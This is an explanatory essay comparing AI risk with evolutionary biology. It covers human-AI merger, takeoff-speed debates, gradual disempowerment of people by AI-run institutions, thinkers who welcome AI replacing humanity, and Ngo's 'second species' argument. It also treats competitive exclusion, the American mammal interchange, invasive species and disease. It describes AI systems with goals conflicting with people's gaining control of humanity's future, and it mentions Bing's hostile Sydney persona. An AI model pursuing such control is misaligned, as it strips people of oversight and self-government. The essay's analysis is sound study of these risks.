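The origin of complex cells is the closest precedent for a merger of this kind, and it suggests that the outcome may not be good for both partners. One microbe, an archaeon, gave rise to the cell's nucleus, and another, a bacterium, became the mitochondrion, which provides most of the cell's energy. According to *Mitochondria at the extremes*, the mitochondrion lost much of its genetic material, and with it control, to the host cell. It kept a few genes and some influence, including a role in triggering the cell's death.

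Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, rejects the optimistic argument that people, as the hosts of AI, would end up in charge as the host cell did with the mitochondrion. He argues that selection on a merged individual would favour whatever arrangement worked best for the whole, regardless of which partner began the merger. Control would tend to go to the part best placed to coordinate information, reproduction and development. In the arrangement that he and Hochberg imagined, AI handles the information while people supply energy and offspring, which puts people in the mitochondrion's position.

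He gives the example of a company, which does not normally reproduce. But if an AI system held its routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge, someone could copy that system to a new site and hire new people to work with it. Companies that copied well would become more common, and they would tend to keep employees who followed the AI's decisions. Employees can still resign and owners can still close a branch, so their position is very different from a mitochondrion's. But the example shows how selection could favour compliant people as well as compliant machines.

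Hochberg is less worried. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports his remark that "many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy" but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. His point concerns the resulting organisation as a whole rather than its parts. He and Rainey also want people to steer the process to preserve human agency, according to the same piece.

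Even the nucleus lacks the kind of control that matters here, because it cannot do without the mitochondrion. Lynch and colleagues explain that the host cell moved its energy production into the mitochondrion and took over many of the mitochondrion's genes, after which each depended on the other. If people merged with AI that completely, they might still direct much of what it did, but they could not switch it off and survive.

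## Whether gradual change keeps people in charge

If technology continues human evolution in small steps, there may never be a separate race of machines to take over.

In *Lucubratio Ebria*, which The Press printed on 29 July 1865, Butler defends this view against his own earlier letter, where he had expected machines to triumph over mankind. He attributes that letter to "a previous correspondent". The article describes an ape that learned to carry a stick. Its descendants carried sticks for so long that they came to walk upright, and they then found that a stick works as a lever. Butler treats every later tool as another limb that people keep outside their bodies. A man's memory "goes in a pocket-book", and a railway train is a giant foot that five hundred people can own at once.

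Mechanical limbs belong to whoever can pay for them. Butler proposes measuring rich men by their horsepower, and calls the Rothschild banking family the most astonishing organisms the world has seen. He adds that a man with a thousand horsepower is more highly organised than a man with one, but not better. So even if machines remain human limbs, very few people might control most of them.

Butler later reworked the article for *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. In the novel, a scholar who loses the argument presents the limb theory. The winner, in the chapters titled *The Machines*, describes people who would accept machine rule. He is horrified that they take comfort in expecting it to come "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches."

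He also doubts that operating a machine gives a person much control over it. An engine driver can stop the train at any time, but he rarely does so except where his employers want him to, because he needs the food and warmth that his wages buy. A manager who can overrule an AI system at any time, but would lose customers by doing so, is in much the same position. The limb theory describes a spade, which stays still until somebody digs with it, better than it describes an AI agent that keeps choosing a company's suppliers while the owner is asleep.

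### Kelly and Kurzweil

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, treats all technologies and the people who use them as one super-organism, which he calls the technium. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kelly said that the technium wants things only as a plant wants light, by leaning toward them without awareness. He thinks it tends, like evolution, toward greater complexity, diversity and specialisation. Just as single cells gave rise to bodies with 250 types of cell, one all-purpose hammer gave rise to dozens of special ones. Kelly thinks human choices make little difference to such trends, and that computing power would probably have followed the same curve even if engineers in Stalinist Russia had invented the silicon chip.

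Kelly leaves people the task of finding the right job for each technology. Spraying DDT over millions of acres of cotton was a terrible use of it, but spraying it around houses prevents malaria. People therefore control how they use a technology, but not whether it exists. Kelly also thinks technology does only slightly more good than harm, but that creating a tenth of a percent more than we destroy each year is enough to build a civilisation. At that rate, the total takes about 700 years to double, and some decades could be terrible even if the average gain held.

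Many biologists reject the idea that evolution pushes in one direction. *Book Review – What Technology Wants* objects that evolutionary change is highly contingent, as the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued. Gould explained the growth of complexity without such a push. Life began with very simple cells, so lineages that changed at random had room to become more complex but hardly any to become simpler. Most organisms still consist of a single cell. According to another review of the book, Kelly concedes that his view of evolutionary progress is unorthodox.

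The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes technology as "a continuation of biological evolution by other means". He argues that evolution uses the products of each stage to create the next, so each stage goes faster. DNA took billions of years, the body plans of animals tens of millions, our own species hundreds of thousands, and the first tools tens of thousands. These dates fall roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic graph, and in a 2007 lecture Kurzweil said that technology therefore appears to emerge "smoothly out of biological evolution". He added that on a linear scale everything seems to have just happened.

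Technological progress can accelerate smoothly and still leave people no time to react. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every ten years, as Kurzweil estimated, and a government takes five years to pass a law. If the government starts now, technology will advance by about six years' worth of progress at today's pace before the law passes. If it starts forty years from now, technology will advance by about 96 years' worth.

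In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) sees no mathematical break in the growth of technology, yet writes that progress "will literally get out of our control" and that people will lose the illusion that they can switch it off. This does not alarm him, because he expects people to merge with their technology, so that whatever takes over will still be human civilisation. To those who stay biological, the new intelligences would seem like "transcendent servants" who met every human need with a trivial part of their powers. Life might be very pleasant for these people, but they would be unable to get rid of the intelligences that served them.

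### Three meanings of "smooth"

People who say a change will be smooth may mean that it will be slow enough to correct before it does lasting harm, that it will be good for people, or that it will stay under human control. None of these implies the others.

If the council hands over one route a year for thirty years, it has plenty of time to change its mind. But it may let the last drivers retire, sell the training centre and forget how to plan a timetable. When fares then rise and the service gets worse, the council cannot go back to running the routes itself. Although the change was slow, the result was bad and the council lost control.

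Now suppose the city switches overnight and sells its old depots. The buses are cheap and never late. Passengers are delighted, but the change was too fast to correct, and the council cannot undo it.

In another city, the council also switches overnight but keeps its drivers on standby. A software fault kills several passengers on the first morning, and the council restores the old service by noon. The council was in control throughout, but the change was harmful and too fast to prevent the deaths.

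### The step from apes to humans

How much time people have to correct problems with AI depends partly on whether small improvements to it have small effects. Yudkowsky has long used human origins to argue that they may not, for example in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same general plan, and the two lineages separated only about six or seven million years ago. Yet humans have travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees have developed none of the technology needed to get there. By analogy, a modest change to an AI system might have a similarly large effect.

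Kurzweil agrees that the step was small, despite his smooth graph. He counts three simple changes: a larger skull, a cortex that can run "what if" experiments, and a hand with a better grip. He thinks they involved only tens of thousands of bytes of information.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that evolution did not select the ancestors of chimpanzees for their ability to make technology. These ancestors were bad at it because it mattered little to their fitness, so once it began to matter, a little selection could improve it a great deal. But AI developers are already trying hard to make their systems useful. Christiano therefore expects them to find the easy improvements early, so that a slightly weaker system with slightly smaller effects will come before any system that transforms the world.

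Christiano calls progress slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Even this slow progress would mean growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded by Christiano's reply. In their 2021 debate, he thought regulation and slow adoption might keep AI out of much of the economy until it was already dangerous. The reply also assumes that improvements come in small pieces, but a single discovery could give AI many new abilities at once, even if developers had been looking hard for it.

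Most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees opened long after the brain had changed. People with brains like ours accumulated knowledge and passed it on for more than 100,000 years before anyone built a rocket. AI systems learn from that knowledge in training, so they do not have to wait for it to accumulate, but they may also already have had much of the gain that culture gave humans. The case therefore does not settle how fast AI will improve, though it does show that slow change alone does not keep a species in control. Our ancestors took more than 200,000 generations to diverge from those of chimpanzees, and no other ape could have noticed what was happening or done anything about it.

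### How people could lose control without a sudden break

Christiano thinks gradual change could be dangerous. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, quote his warning that machine learning will help people "get what we can measure", which could lead to "a slow-rolling catastrophe". Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* also predicts gradual change, with AI working its way into existing institutions bit by bit because evolution is incremental. It then imagines two countries in which AI does all the work. The one that spends less on its people grows stronger, may take over the other, and might eventually dispense with its own people too.

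Kulveit and colleagues explain how this could begin in countries like today's. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, shop and protest, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human work. The need for human work is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI removed that need, institutions could gradually stop serving people even if no AI rebelled.

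In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A company that replaces its staff with AI cuts its costs, and its competitors have to do the same. Wages may rise at first, while people still do the tasks that machines cannot, and then collapse before automation is complete. As wages fall, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. In the milder outcome, people live well on investments or state payments but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

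Governments would also need people less. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending. A strike that halves both for a month costs it 40% of that month's revenue. If AI companies later provide 95% of the revenue, the same strike costs it 2.5%. Workers would then have lost most of their power, even though they could still legally strike. An automated army would also remove the check that soldiers provide when they refuse to fire on a crowd.

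Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and urges governments to tax AI before they lose their reason to care for citizens. Its claim that most people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty is wrong. Most Saudi citizens are far from destitute, and the state gives them free health care, but they cannot vote out their king. Saudi Arabia is therefore a better example of people being provided for without controlling their government. Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily.

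Kulveit and colleagues apply natural selection most directly to culture. Ideas compete to spread, and an idea that ruined the communities that held it used to disappear with them. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on, such an idea could survive without thriving human communities. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make an unrelated model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, behave like Sydney. But people posted the conversations, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour, so in this case people still control what spreads.

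A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. If a government taxes AI and distributes the money, people can still buy what they need, but they then rely on the government for income when it no longer needs them.

### Whether people would let it happen

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson replies that people who lose their wages can still own companies and land. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they earn wages, governments can tax them. The owners would also do the spending, so businesses and entertainers would still have to please people. But most people own little, so Davidson expects power to become concentrated among a few people rather than be lost by everyone. He finds it hard to see why presidents and company heads, with truthful AI to warn them, would compete so recklessly that they lost control too.

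This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but everyone outside the small group that kept it still would. Owners can also grow richer while their influence shrinks. If their wealth grows by 5% a year and the economy by 20%, after ten years they are 63% richer but own only about a quarter of their former share. Kulveit and colleagues mention England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Davidson expects AI to invest so well on people's behalf that their wealth keeps pace with the economy. That would protect their share if the AI is loyal and the law lets people buy into whatever is growing fastest.

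Someone can also keep formal power after losing actual control. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King does not decide how to spend them. People noticed kings losing this power, however. Charles I was executed in 1649 and James II lost his throne in 1688, both after conflicts with Parliament.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out such conflicts. In his view, these scenarios include feedback that speeds up a loss of influence but not feedback that could slow it, such as political movements and changes of public mood. He also points out that people act on what they expect. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it, and fear of advanced AI could likewise cause upheaval before the AI arrives.

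Butler imagined such a backlash in *Erewhon*, where the people destroy every invention of the previous 271 years and civil wars then nearly ruin the country. Resistance can evidently interrupt a gradual change, though at the risk of great damage, and it is most effective while institutions still need the people who resist.

Davidson suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until the problem begins to appear, when people will understand it better and can use AI to help. This is the best argument that gradual change is safe, but it works only if people can still correct the problem by the time they see a reason to, and they might not be able to. In the strike example, workers have the most power at the start, when wages may be rising and few have any cause to complain.

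Relying on AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses that term only for cases where people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A city that runs its buses with AI but keeps training drivers can still go back to using them.

One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve the problem. Corrigibility would make reversal easier, but a company's AI could accept all the company's corrections while helping the company escape the influence of workers, customers and voters.

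### People who welcome replacement

Some thinkers expect human control to end and do not regard this as a loss. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children". In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that they could quickly displace people, much as placental mammals displaced South America's marsupials. He thought people should give them every advantage and bow out when they had nothing more to contribute. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that replacement by AI is inevitable, so people should prepare for it instead of resisting it. Both broadly agree with Hendrycks that competition leads toward the end of human control, but unlike him, they do not think people should try to prevent it.

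An evolutionary trend cannot settle that disagreement, because selection favours whatever leaves more copies, whether or not it is worth having. Darwin told Asa Gray in 1860 that he could not believe a benevolent God had designed wasps whose larvae feed inside living caterpillars. Evolution produced those wasps just as it produced the human brain. Kulveit and colleagues note that selection often improves animals' welfare, since healthy animals usually leave more offspring, but only as a by-product. Inevitability does not make an outcome good either, and few people would choose to die sooner because death is inevitable.

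To show that replacement would be good, Moravec and Sutton would need to show that the machines' existence would be worth something. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bostrom's image of a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that keeps growing although nobody in it is conscious. Such a civilisation could win every competition. Parents are usually glad that their children will outlive them, but they know that children can be happy and do not need to displace their parents.

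People who oppose replacement need reasons too. The Erewhonian who wants to destroy the machines cannot bear to think that his descendants might not be human, and he says he would lose all self-respect if even one of his ancestors had not been. Butler's readers would have recognized the satire, because Darwin had published *The Descent of Man* the year before. A better objection to replacement is that nobody yet knows whether machines can have lives worth living, and people who had given up control could not reverse the decision if it turned out that machines cannot.

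## What the record of extinction shows about competition

Moravec's comparison of people with South America's marsupials relies on a familiar account of extinction, in which a superior species arrives, competes with the residents and eliminates them. Ecologists have equations for when competition will eliminate a species, but fossils and historical records contain surprisingly few clear cases of this happening.

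### The competition equations

The standard model bears the names of the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. It starts from a species whose growth slows as it fills its habitat, and adds a competitor:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂) / K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁) / K₂)

- N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of the two species, and dN/dt is the rate at which each number changes.
- r is a species' growth rate when both species are rare.
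- K is its carrying capacity, the number that the habitat can support without the competitor.
- α₁₂ is the effect of one member of species 2 on the growth of species 1, compared with the effect of one more member of species 1. If it is 0.5, two competitors do as much harm as one extra member of the species itself. α₂₁ is the effect in the other direction.

To find out whether species 1 can survive, imagine that it has become very rare while species 2 has reached its carrying capacity. The competitors then count as α₁₂K₂ members of species 1. If that is less than K₁, species 1 still has room to grow and recovers. If it is more, species 1 dies out. The same test applies to species 2, so there are three possible outcomes:

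- If K₁ > α₁₂K₂ and K₂ > α₂₁K₁, both species persist.
- If only one species passes its test, it eliminates the other.
- If neither passes, the winner is whichever species has a large enough head start.

When both persist, species 1 settles at (K₁ − α₁₂K₂) / (1 − α₁₂α₂₁), and swapping the subscripts gives the number for species 2.

Suppose both carrying capacities are 100 and both competition coefficients are 0.5. A full population of 100 competitors then limits a species only as much as 50 of its own members would, so each species can recover when it is rare. Both settle at 50/0.75, or about 67. The habitat then holds about 133 animals, more than either species could reach alone, because the two do not need exactly the same things.

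If α₁₂ rises to 1.2 and nothing else changes, 100 members of species 2 limit the growth of species 1 as much as 120 of its own members would. Because 120 is more than the carrying capacity of species 1, species 1 dies out and species 2 rises to 100.

Weak competition can have the same result. If both coefficients are 0.5 again and the habitat can support 300 of species 2, each competitor counts for only half, but all 300 together count as 150, and species 1 dies out. Any carrying capacity above 200 for species 2 would be enough.

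The growth rates affect how long exclusion takes, although they do not appear in these conditions. Suppose species 1 could grow by 10% a year in an empty habitat. Once rare, it would shrink by about 5% a year in the presence of 300 competitors, halving every 14 years. With 201 competitors, it would still die out, but its population would take nearly 1,400 years to halve.

Ecologists use the term competitive exclusion for cases where one species eliminates another by using the same limiting resource more effectively. In the 1930s the biologist Georgy Gause produced it in the laboratory with *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. When he grew two species together on the same food, one died out. But the losing species could live alongside a third species that fed in a different part of the tube.

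In later theory, "more effectively" means being able to survive on less of a scarce resource. If one alga can maintain its population on 2 units of phosphorus and another needs 3, the first will reduce the supply to 2 and the second will starve. They can coexist if nitrogen is also scarce and the second alga needs less of it. In the wild, species also differ in where they live, and predators, diseases and changes in the weather keep interrupting competition. The equations can be used to work out what competition could do in a constant habitat, but not how often it has eliminated species in nature.

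### The American interchange

South America was an island continent for tens of millions of years. Its mammalian predators were the sparassodonts, relatives of the marsupials, and its hoofed mammals belonged to groups that no longer exist. About three million years ago the Isthmus of Panama joined South America to North America, and animals crossed in both directions. Today 45% of South America's mammal genera descend from northern immigrants, while 10% of North America's, excluding Central America, descend from southern ones.

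The older explanation was that northern mammals were better competitors. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, tested this and other possibilities with nearly 20,000 fossil records. Northern mammals might have crossed more often or split into more new genera after they arrived, southern mammals might have died out faster, or the north might have had more genera that could cross.

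In the Pleistocene, which began 2.6 million years ago, genera crossed at similar rates in both directions, 0.65 per genus per million years going south and 0.60 going north. The immigrants' rates of diversification did not differ significantly either, though these estimates are imprecise. Extinction rates did differ clearly. In the Pliocene, the preceding 2.7 million years, native genera died out at a rate of 0.32 per million years in South America and 0.18 in North America. This left South America with about half as many native genera as North America, so fewer could cross.

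Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators*, found that sparassodonts began to decline about 17 million years ago, when species started dying out faster than new ones formed. The placental carnivores that could have outcompeted them did not arrive from the north until between nine and three million years ago. The sparassodonts' extinction rate had no significant correlation with the number of other predators, but it was significantly lower when some of their prey were more diverse.

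New fossils from Mexico add to the evidence on timing. *A 10-million-year biogeographic holding pen primed the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Tseng, Kahn and colleagues, 2026) nearly doubles the Mexican fossil record and reports that northern mammals had gathered there by ten million years ago, though most had no land route south until about seven million years ago. South America had a net loss of native genera between 7.9 and 6.9 million years ago, when the crossings were only beginning, and another between 3.9 and 2.9 million years ago, just before the main wave.

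Tseng and colleagues still do not rule out competition. They suggest that northern mammals had become hardier through long contact with immigrants from Eurasia, and that some southern mammals were less able to evolve a different body size or tolerate drought. Florida State University, where two of them work, went further and described many southern mammals as "outcompeted" in a caption to *FSU geologists discover North, South American mammals mingled before continental connection*. Carrillo had said in an interview with Azar (2020) that the story of southern mammals being less competitive was oversimplified.

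*No evidence for niche competition* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compared the climates in which fossils of two sabre-toothed predators occur. *Thylacosmilus* was a South American sparassodont of about 117 kg, and *Smilodon* was a cat with similar teeth that came from the north. On a scale from 0 to 1, the climates of *Thylacosmilus* overlapped by only 0.1 with those of the *Smilodon* species most widespread in South America, although the two predators look like the ideal case for competitive exclusion. The overlap with another *Smilodon* species was 0.34, but that species has left no known fossils in Argentina, where all the *Thylacosmilus* fossils come from. The main comparison used 12 fossil records of *Thylacosmilus* and 16 of the two *Smilodon* species, too few to establish that the animals never met.

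In the Pampas of Argentina, 37% of genera and 53% of species disappear from the fossil record about 3.3 million years ago, just above a layer with evidence of a meteorite impact. Carrillo and colleagues mention the impact and a shift to a cooler, drier climate as possible causes other than northern competitors. The climatic explanation is not settled, because Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, cite research that links South America's mammal extinctions to warm periods instead.

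Northern mammals may have done much of their damage as predators. Native hoofed mammals had never lived with placental carnivores, whereas the deer, camels and peccaries from the north had evolved alongside them. Carrillo and colleagues consider this a more plausible reason for the natives' decline than competition over food. Carnivores and even-toed hoofed mammals were the only two northern orders with more immigrant genera than chance would predict.

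### Introduced species

Extinctions that followed people's introduction of species are recent enough for biologists to study the cause more directly. Invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, according to *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts* from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity. They were the only driver in 16%, the Mail & Guardian reported. A 2020 review, *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, gives lower shares of 261 out of 782 extinct animal species and 39 out of 153 extinct plant species, but invasive species were still the most frequent cause in both groups.

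Sax and Gaines report in *Species Invasions and Extinction* that introduced predators have caused many extinctions of native animals on islands, while competition from introduced plants has caused few extinctions of native plants. Oceanic islands now typically have almost exactly as many naturalised plant species as native ones. Among vertebrates, predators such as foxes, cats and rats caused four-fifths of the extinctions linked to invading species, according to The New York Times (2008).

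"If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives," Sax told the newspaper. But a competitor's advantage often depends on the soil, climate or food supply, so the weaker species may survive elsewhere. The brown tree snake, a predator, faced no such limits on Guam and eliminated most of the island's 25 resident bird species.

A predator that eats only one kind of prey will usually go hungry before it catches the last one. But many introduced predators have something else to eat. Suppose an island's birds can increase by 20% a year and each cat kills 1% of them. With more than 20 cats, the birds decline. If the cats ate only birds, their numbers would fall too, but if rabbits support 50 cats, the cats will go on killing about half the birds each year however rare the birds become.

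Ecologists call this hyper-predation, and *Predation on endangered species by human-subsidized domestic cats on Tokunoshima Island* describes how introduced rabbits, rats and mice may sustain feral cats in this way. A mathematical analysis, *Persistent prey species in the Lotka–Volterra apparent competition system*, shows that the prey with the lowest ratio of growth rate to vulnerability disappear. In the example, the birds' ratio is 20, the number of cats they can withstand. Someone who saw only that rabbits had spread and birds had vanished might blame competition, although the rabbits never took anything the birds needed.

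It can be hard to prove even that predators caused an extinction. *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions of Australia's endemic mammals* (2025) questions much of the evidence for a well-known example. It accepts, however, that if extinctions really are concentrated among mammals of the size that foxes and cats hunt, the pattern is compelling, and that nobody has offered another explanation for it.

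Davis (2003) concluded in *Biotic Globalization* that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, compared with habitat loss, predators and other natural enemies. Insects are a partial exception. *Invasive alien insects represent a clear but variable threat to biodiversity* (2023) lists competition as the most common harmful effect of invasive insects, and several invasive ants, including the Argentine ant, have driven native species locally extinct by outcompeting them. These losses do not contradict Davis's conclusion about global extinction, because a species that disappears from one area may survive elsewhere.

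Competition may also need more time to cause extinctions. *Interspecific competition with the American Xanthium orientale* (2025) reports garden experiments in which a cocklebur native to the Old World grew less and ripened fewer fruits beside its American relative. The Old World plant has almost disappeared from parts of its range. In the models of *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* (2018), an invader that has left its natural enemies behind, and that people keep bringing in, can eventually eliminate similar native species. Abundances change gradually first, and extinction is most likely when the environment is also changing. Many introductions are only a century or two old. The species that face 201 competitors in the earlier example would have lost less than a tenth of their numbers by now, so the small number of extinctions so far is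 weak evidence that competition is harmless.

### The megafauna and the Neanderthals

Many of the world's largest land animals died out near the end of the last ice age. South America lost its giant ground sloths, car-sized armadillo relatives and last large native hoofed mammals between about 12,900 and 11,700 years ago. Researchers attribute these extinctions to people, climate change or both, but *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models in South American Pleistocene* (2026) describes the evidence as inconclusive.

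The argument for blaming people is that many of these animals had survived earlier swings between cold and warm periods, when no humans hunted in the Americas. The effects of people and climate are easier to separate in New Zealand, because people arrived there long after the ice age. They wiped out the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, within about two centuries. In the Americas, however, people spread at roughly the same time as the climate changed, and archaeologists have found few sites where hunters clearly killed the extinct species.

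Large animals breed slowly, so hunters would not have needed to kill many to wipe them out. A population of 10,000 that can grow by 5% a year will fall to about ten in 340 years if hunters take 7% a year. Hunting would not necessarily have stopped when the animals became scarce, since people could live on smaller game and plants and still kill a giant sloth whenever they met one.

*Phylogenetic evidence that migratory behavior increases ungulate extinction rates* (2026) includes 51 extinct species of hoofed mammals in its dataset. Of these, 29 disappeared between about 14,000 and 10,000 years ago, and 24 of those 29 could probably migrate. This pattern is consistent with both hunting and climate change as explanations. Migrating herds follow routes that hunters can learn, but they also depend on several habitats, any of which a changing climate could spoil. Competition plays only a small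 part in either explanation, because hunting is predation and climate change can cause extinctions without a rival species.

Competition is a more serious possibility for the Neanderthals, who disappeared about 40,000 years ago, several thousand years after modern humans began to spread through Europe. Both hunted large animals and used the same kinds of shelter. If modern humans could get more food from the same land, they would have been like the species with a carrying capacity of 300, and could have displaced the Neanderthals by numbers alone, even if they had no advantage as individuals.

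But Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, which are vulnerable to inbreeding and to a few bad years in a row, and Europe's climate was swinging sharply at the time. They might have died out even if modern humans had never arrived. They also had children with modern humans, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa inherited 1% to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, so some of the population was absorbed rather than eliminated. Researchers have not agreed on how much each factor mattered, and it may have differed by region.

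### Parasites, hosts and arms races

Boudry argued that feral AI would be unlikely to destroy humanity because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A deadly disease spreads less easily as its hosts become scarce, so some usually survive. Suppose that a disease kills every frog it infects, and that each sick frog infects one other for every 50 healthy frogs in the pond. With 100 frogs, each sick frog infects two others at first. Once fewer than 50 healthy frogs remain, each sick frog infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak begins to fade. In the standard model of an epidemic, about 20 of the 100 frogs escape infection.

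The threshold may not save the frogs. If the pond starts with 500 frogs, each sick one infects ten others at first, and the disease spreads so fast that the number of frogs falls far below the threshold before the disease fades. The same model then predicts that less than one frog survives. A few frogs in a real pond might resist or avoid the infection, but the model doesn't guarantee it.

Parasites can also evolve to do less harm, because a dead host stops passing them on. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first the virus killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become more common because their hosts lived longer and infected more rabbits. By then the rabbits were also evolving resistance. But selection favours whichever strain infects the most new hosts, and that strain may still be deadly.

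Amphibians are the most important counterexample. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects their skin and upsets the balance of salts and water in their bodies. *Chytridiomycosis Outbreak in a Chilean Giant Frog* (2021) links it to declines in more than 500 species, including at least 90 presumed extinctions. *Bioclimatic and anthropogenic variables shape the occurrence of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* (2021) notes that some researchers dispute that estimate. But biologists saw some of the collapses happen. In *Witnessing extinction in real time* (2018), a biologist describes returning in December 1996 to a protected site in Central America, where the habitat was intact and the weather perfect for frogs, and finding dozens of them dead or dying.

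The fungus can do this because it does not depend on the species it is destroying. Some amphibians tolerate the infection and go on shedding the fungus while more susceptible species around them die, according to *Amphibian chytridiomycosis*. The tolerant species sustain the fungus as the rabbits sustain the cats. Suppose a susceptible population can grow by 20% a year, but infection from tolerant neighbours kills 40% of it each year, however few are left. A population of 1,000 would fall to a single frog in about 21 years.

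A pathogen that can survive outside its hosts has a similar advantage. In *Riders of a Modern-Day Ark* (2008), the ecologist Ross Alford strongly suspected that the fungus also lives on things other than amphibians. Scarcity also protects a species less when the survivors still gather in one place, as many frogs do to breed. A species confined to a single mountain or island may have so few members that after a disease kills some of them, accidents can kill the rest.

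Disease can also look like competition. Grey squirrels from North America have replaced red squirrels in most of England and Wales. The two species compete for food, and the greys also carry a pox virus that rarely harms them but kills most of the reds that catch it.

A related claim is that arms races between species rarely end in permanent victory, because each improvement on one side favours a response on the other. Rough-skinned newts in western North America contain enough poison to kill a person, and the garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance to it. In some places the snakes have won, at least for now, because no local newt is poisonous enough to stop them. The newts survive there, perhaps because the snakes also eat other prey.

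The evidence for this claim is biased because biologists can only study living arms races between species that have both survived, which leaves out those that ended in extinction. An arms race also takes many generations of contact to develop. Guam's birds had evolved without a predator like the brown tree snake. The chytrid fungus probably spread from East Asia only in the past century, largely through the trade in live amphibians, and many of the frogs it reached died out before they could evolve a defence.

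## Whether AI is like a rival species

The fossil record offers little support for Moravec's account of the marsupials, but his account is only one of several comparisons between AI and a rival species. Others compare people to gorillas or working horses. Each depends on a different premise and leads to a different prediction.

### Marsupials, gorillas and horses

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a Wired essay by a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, quotes Moravec's claim that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". Moravec applied this claim to a completely free market, where robot companies competing with one another for matter, energy and space would bid up prices until people could not afford to live. The robots would not need to attack anyone for this to happen. Joy thought robots especially dangerous because one robot might make many copies of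 itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

Moravec's conclusion depends less on the comparison with marsupials than on the assumption of a completely free market, and he added that the market is not completely free. He thought governments could tax robot labour and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. If machines produced a thousand times what people needed to live on, a tax of 0.1% would be enough, but people would have to keep control of the government that collected it.

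Stuart Russell calls a related worry the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Humans became more intelligent, and the fate of gorillas now depends on them. Boudry and Friederich quote Russell as asking "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines.

The gorilla problem is about power more than extinction. Mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s, and conservation has since raised their numbers to around 1,000, according to Information Matters. People chose to save them and the gorillas had no say, which shows that a species can survive after losing control of its future. The key premise is that more intelligent machines would also have aims of their own, as humans did long before they had power over gorillas.

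Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls the general form of this worry the "second species" argument. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and the argument has four steps:

1. People will build AI that is much more intelligent than they are.
2. These systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals.
3. By default, those goals will conflict with what people want.
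4. The systems will then gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo is most confident about step 1, followed by steps 4, 3 and 2, assuming each time that the earlier steps hold. The conclusion needs all four steps, so their probabilities multiply. For example, if steps 1 to 4 had probabilities of 95%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the conclusion's probability would be about 32%. Raising step 2 from 60% to 90% would bring it to about 48%.

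The comparison with humans also helps least with step 2. Ngo points out that humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive as well as intelligence, so we can't tell from human history what intelligence would do without that drive. He concedes that his arguments about AI's goals may be too anthropomorphic, but doubts that anyone can reason about such systems without some anthropomorphism.

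None of the four steps requires AI to be a species or to have evolved. Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, gives a shorter version of the argument, in which AI is frightening because it would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans. Carlsmith likes this as an intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic". The shorter version leaves out the steps about goals, which are the most disputed.

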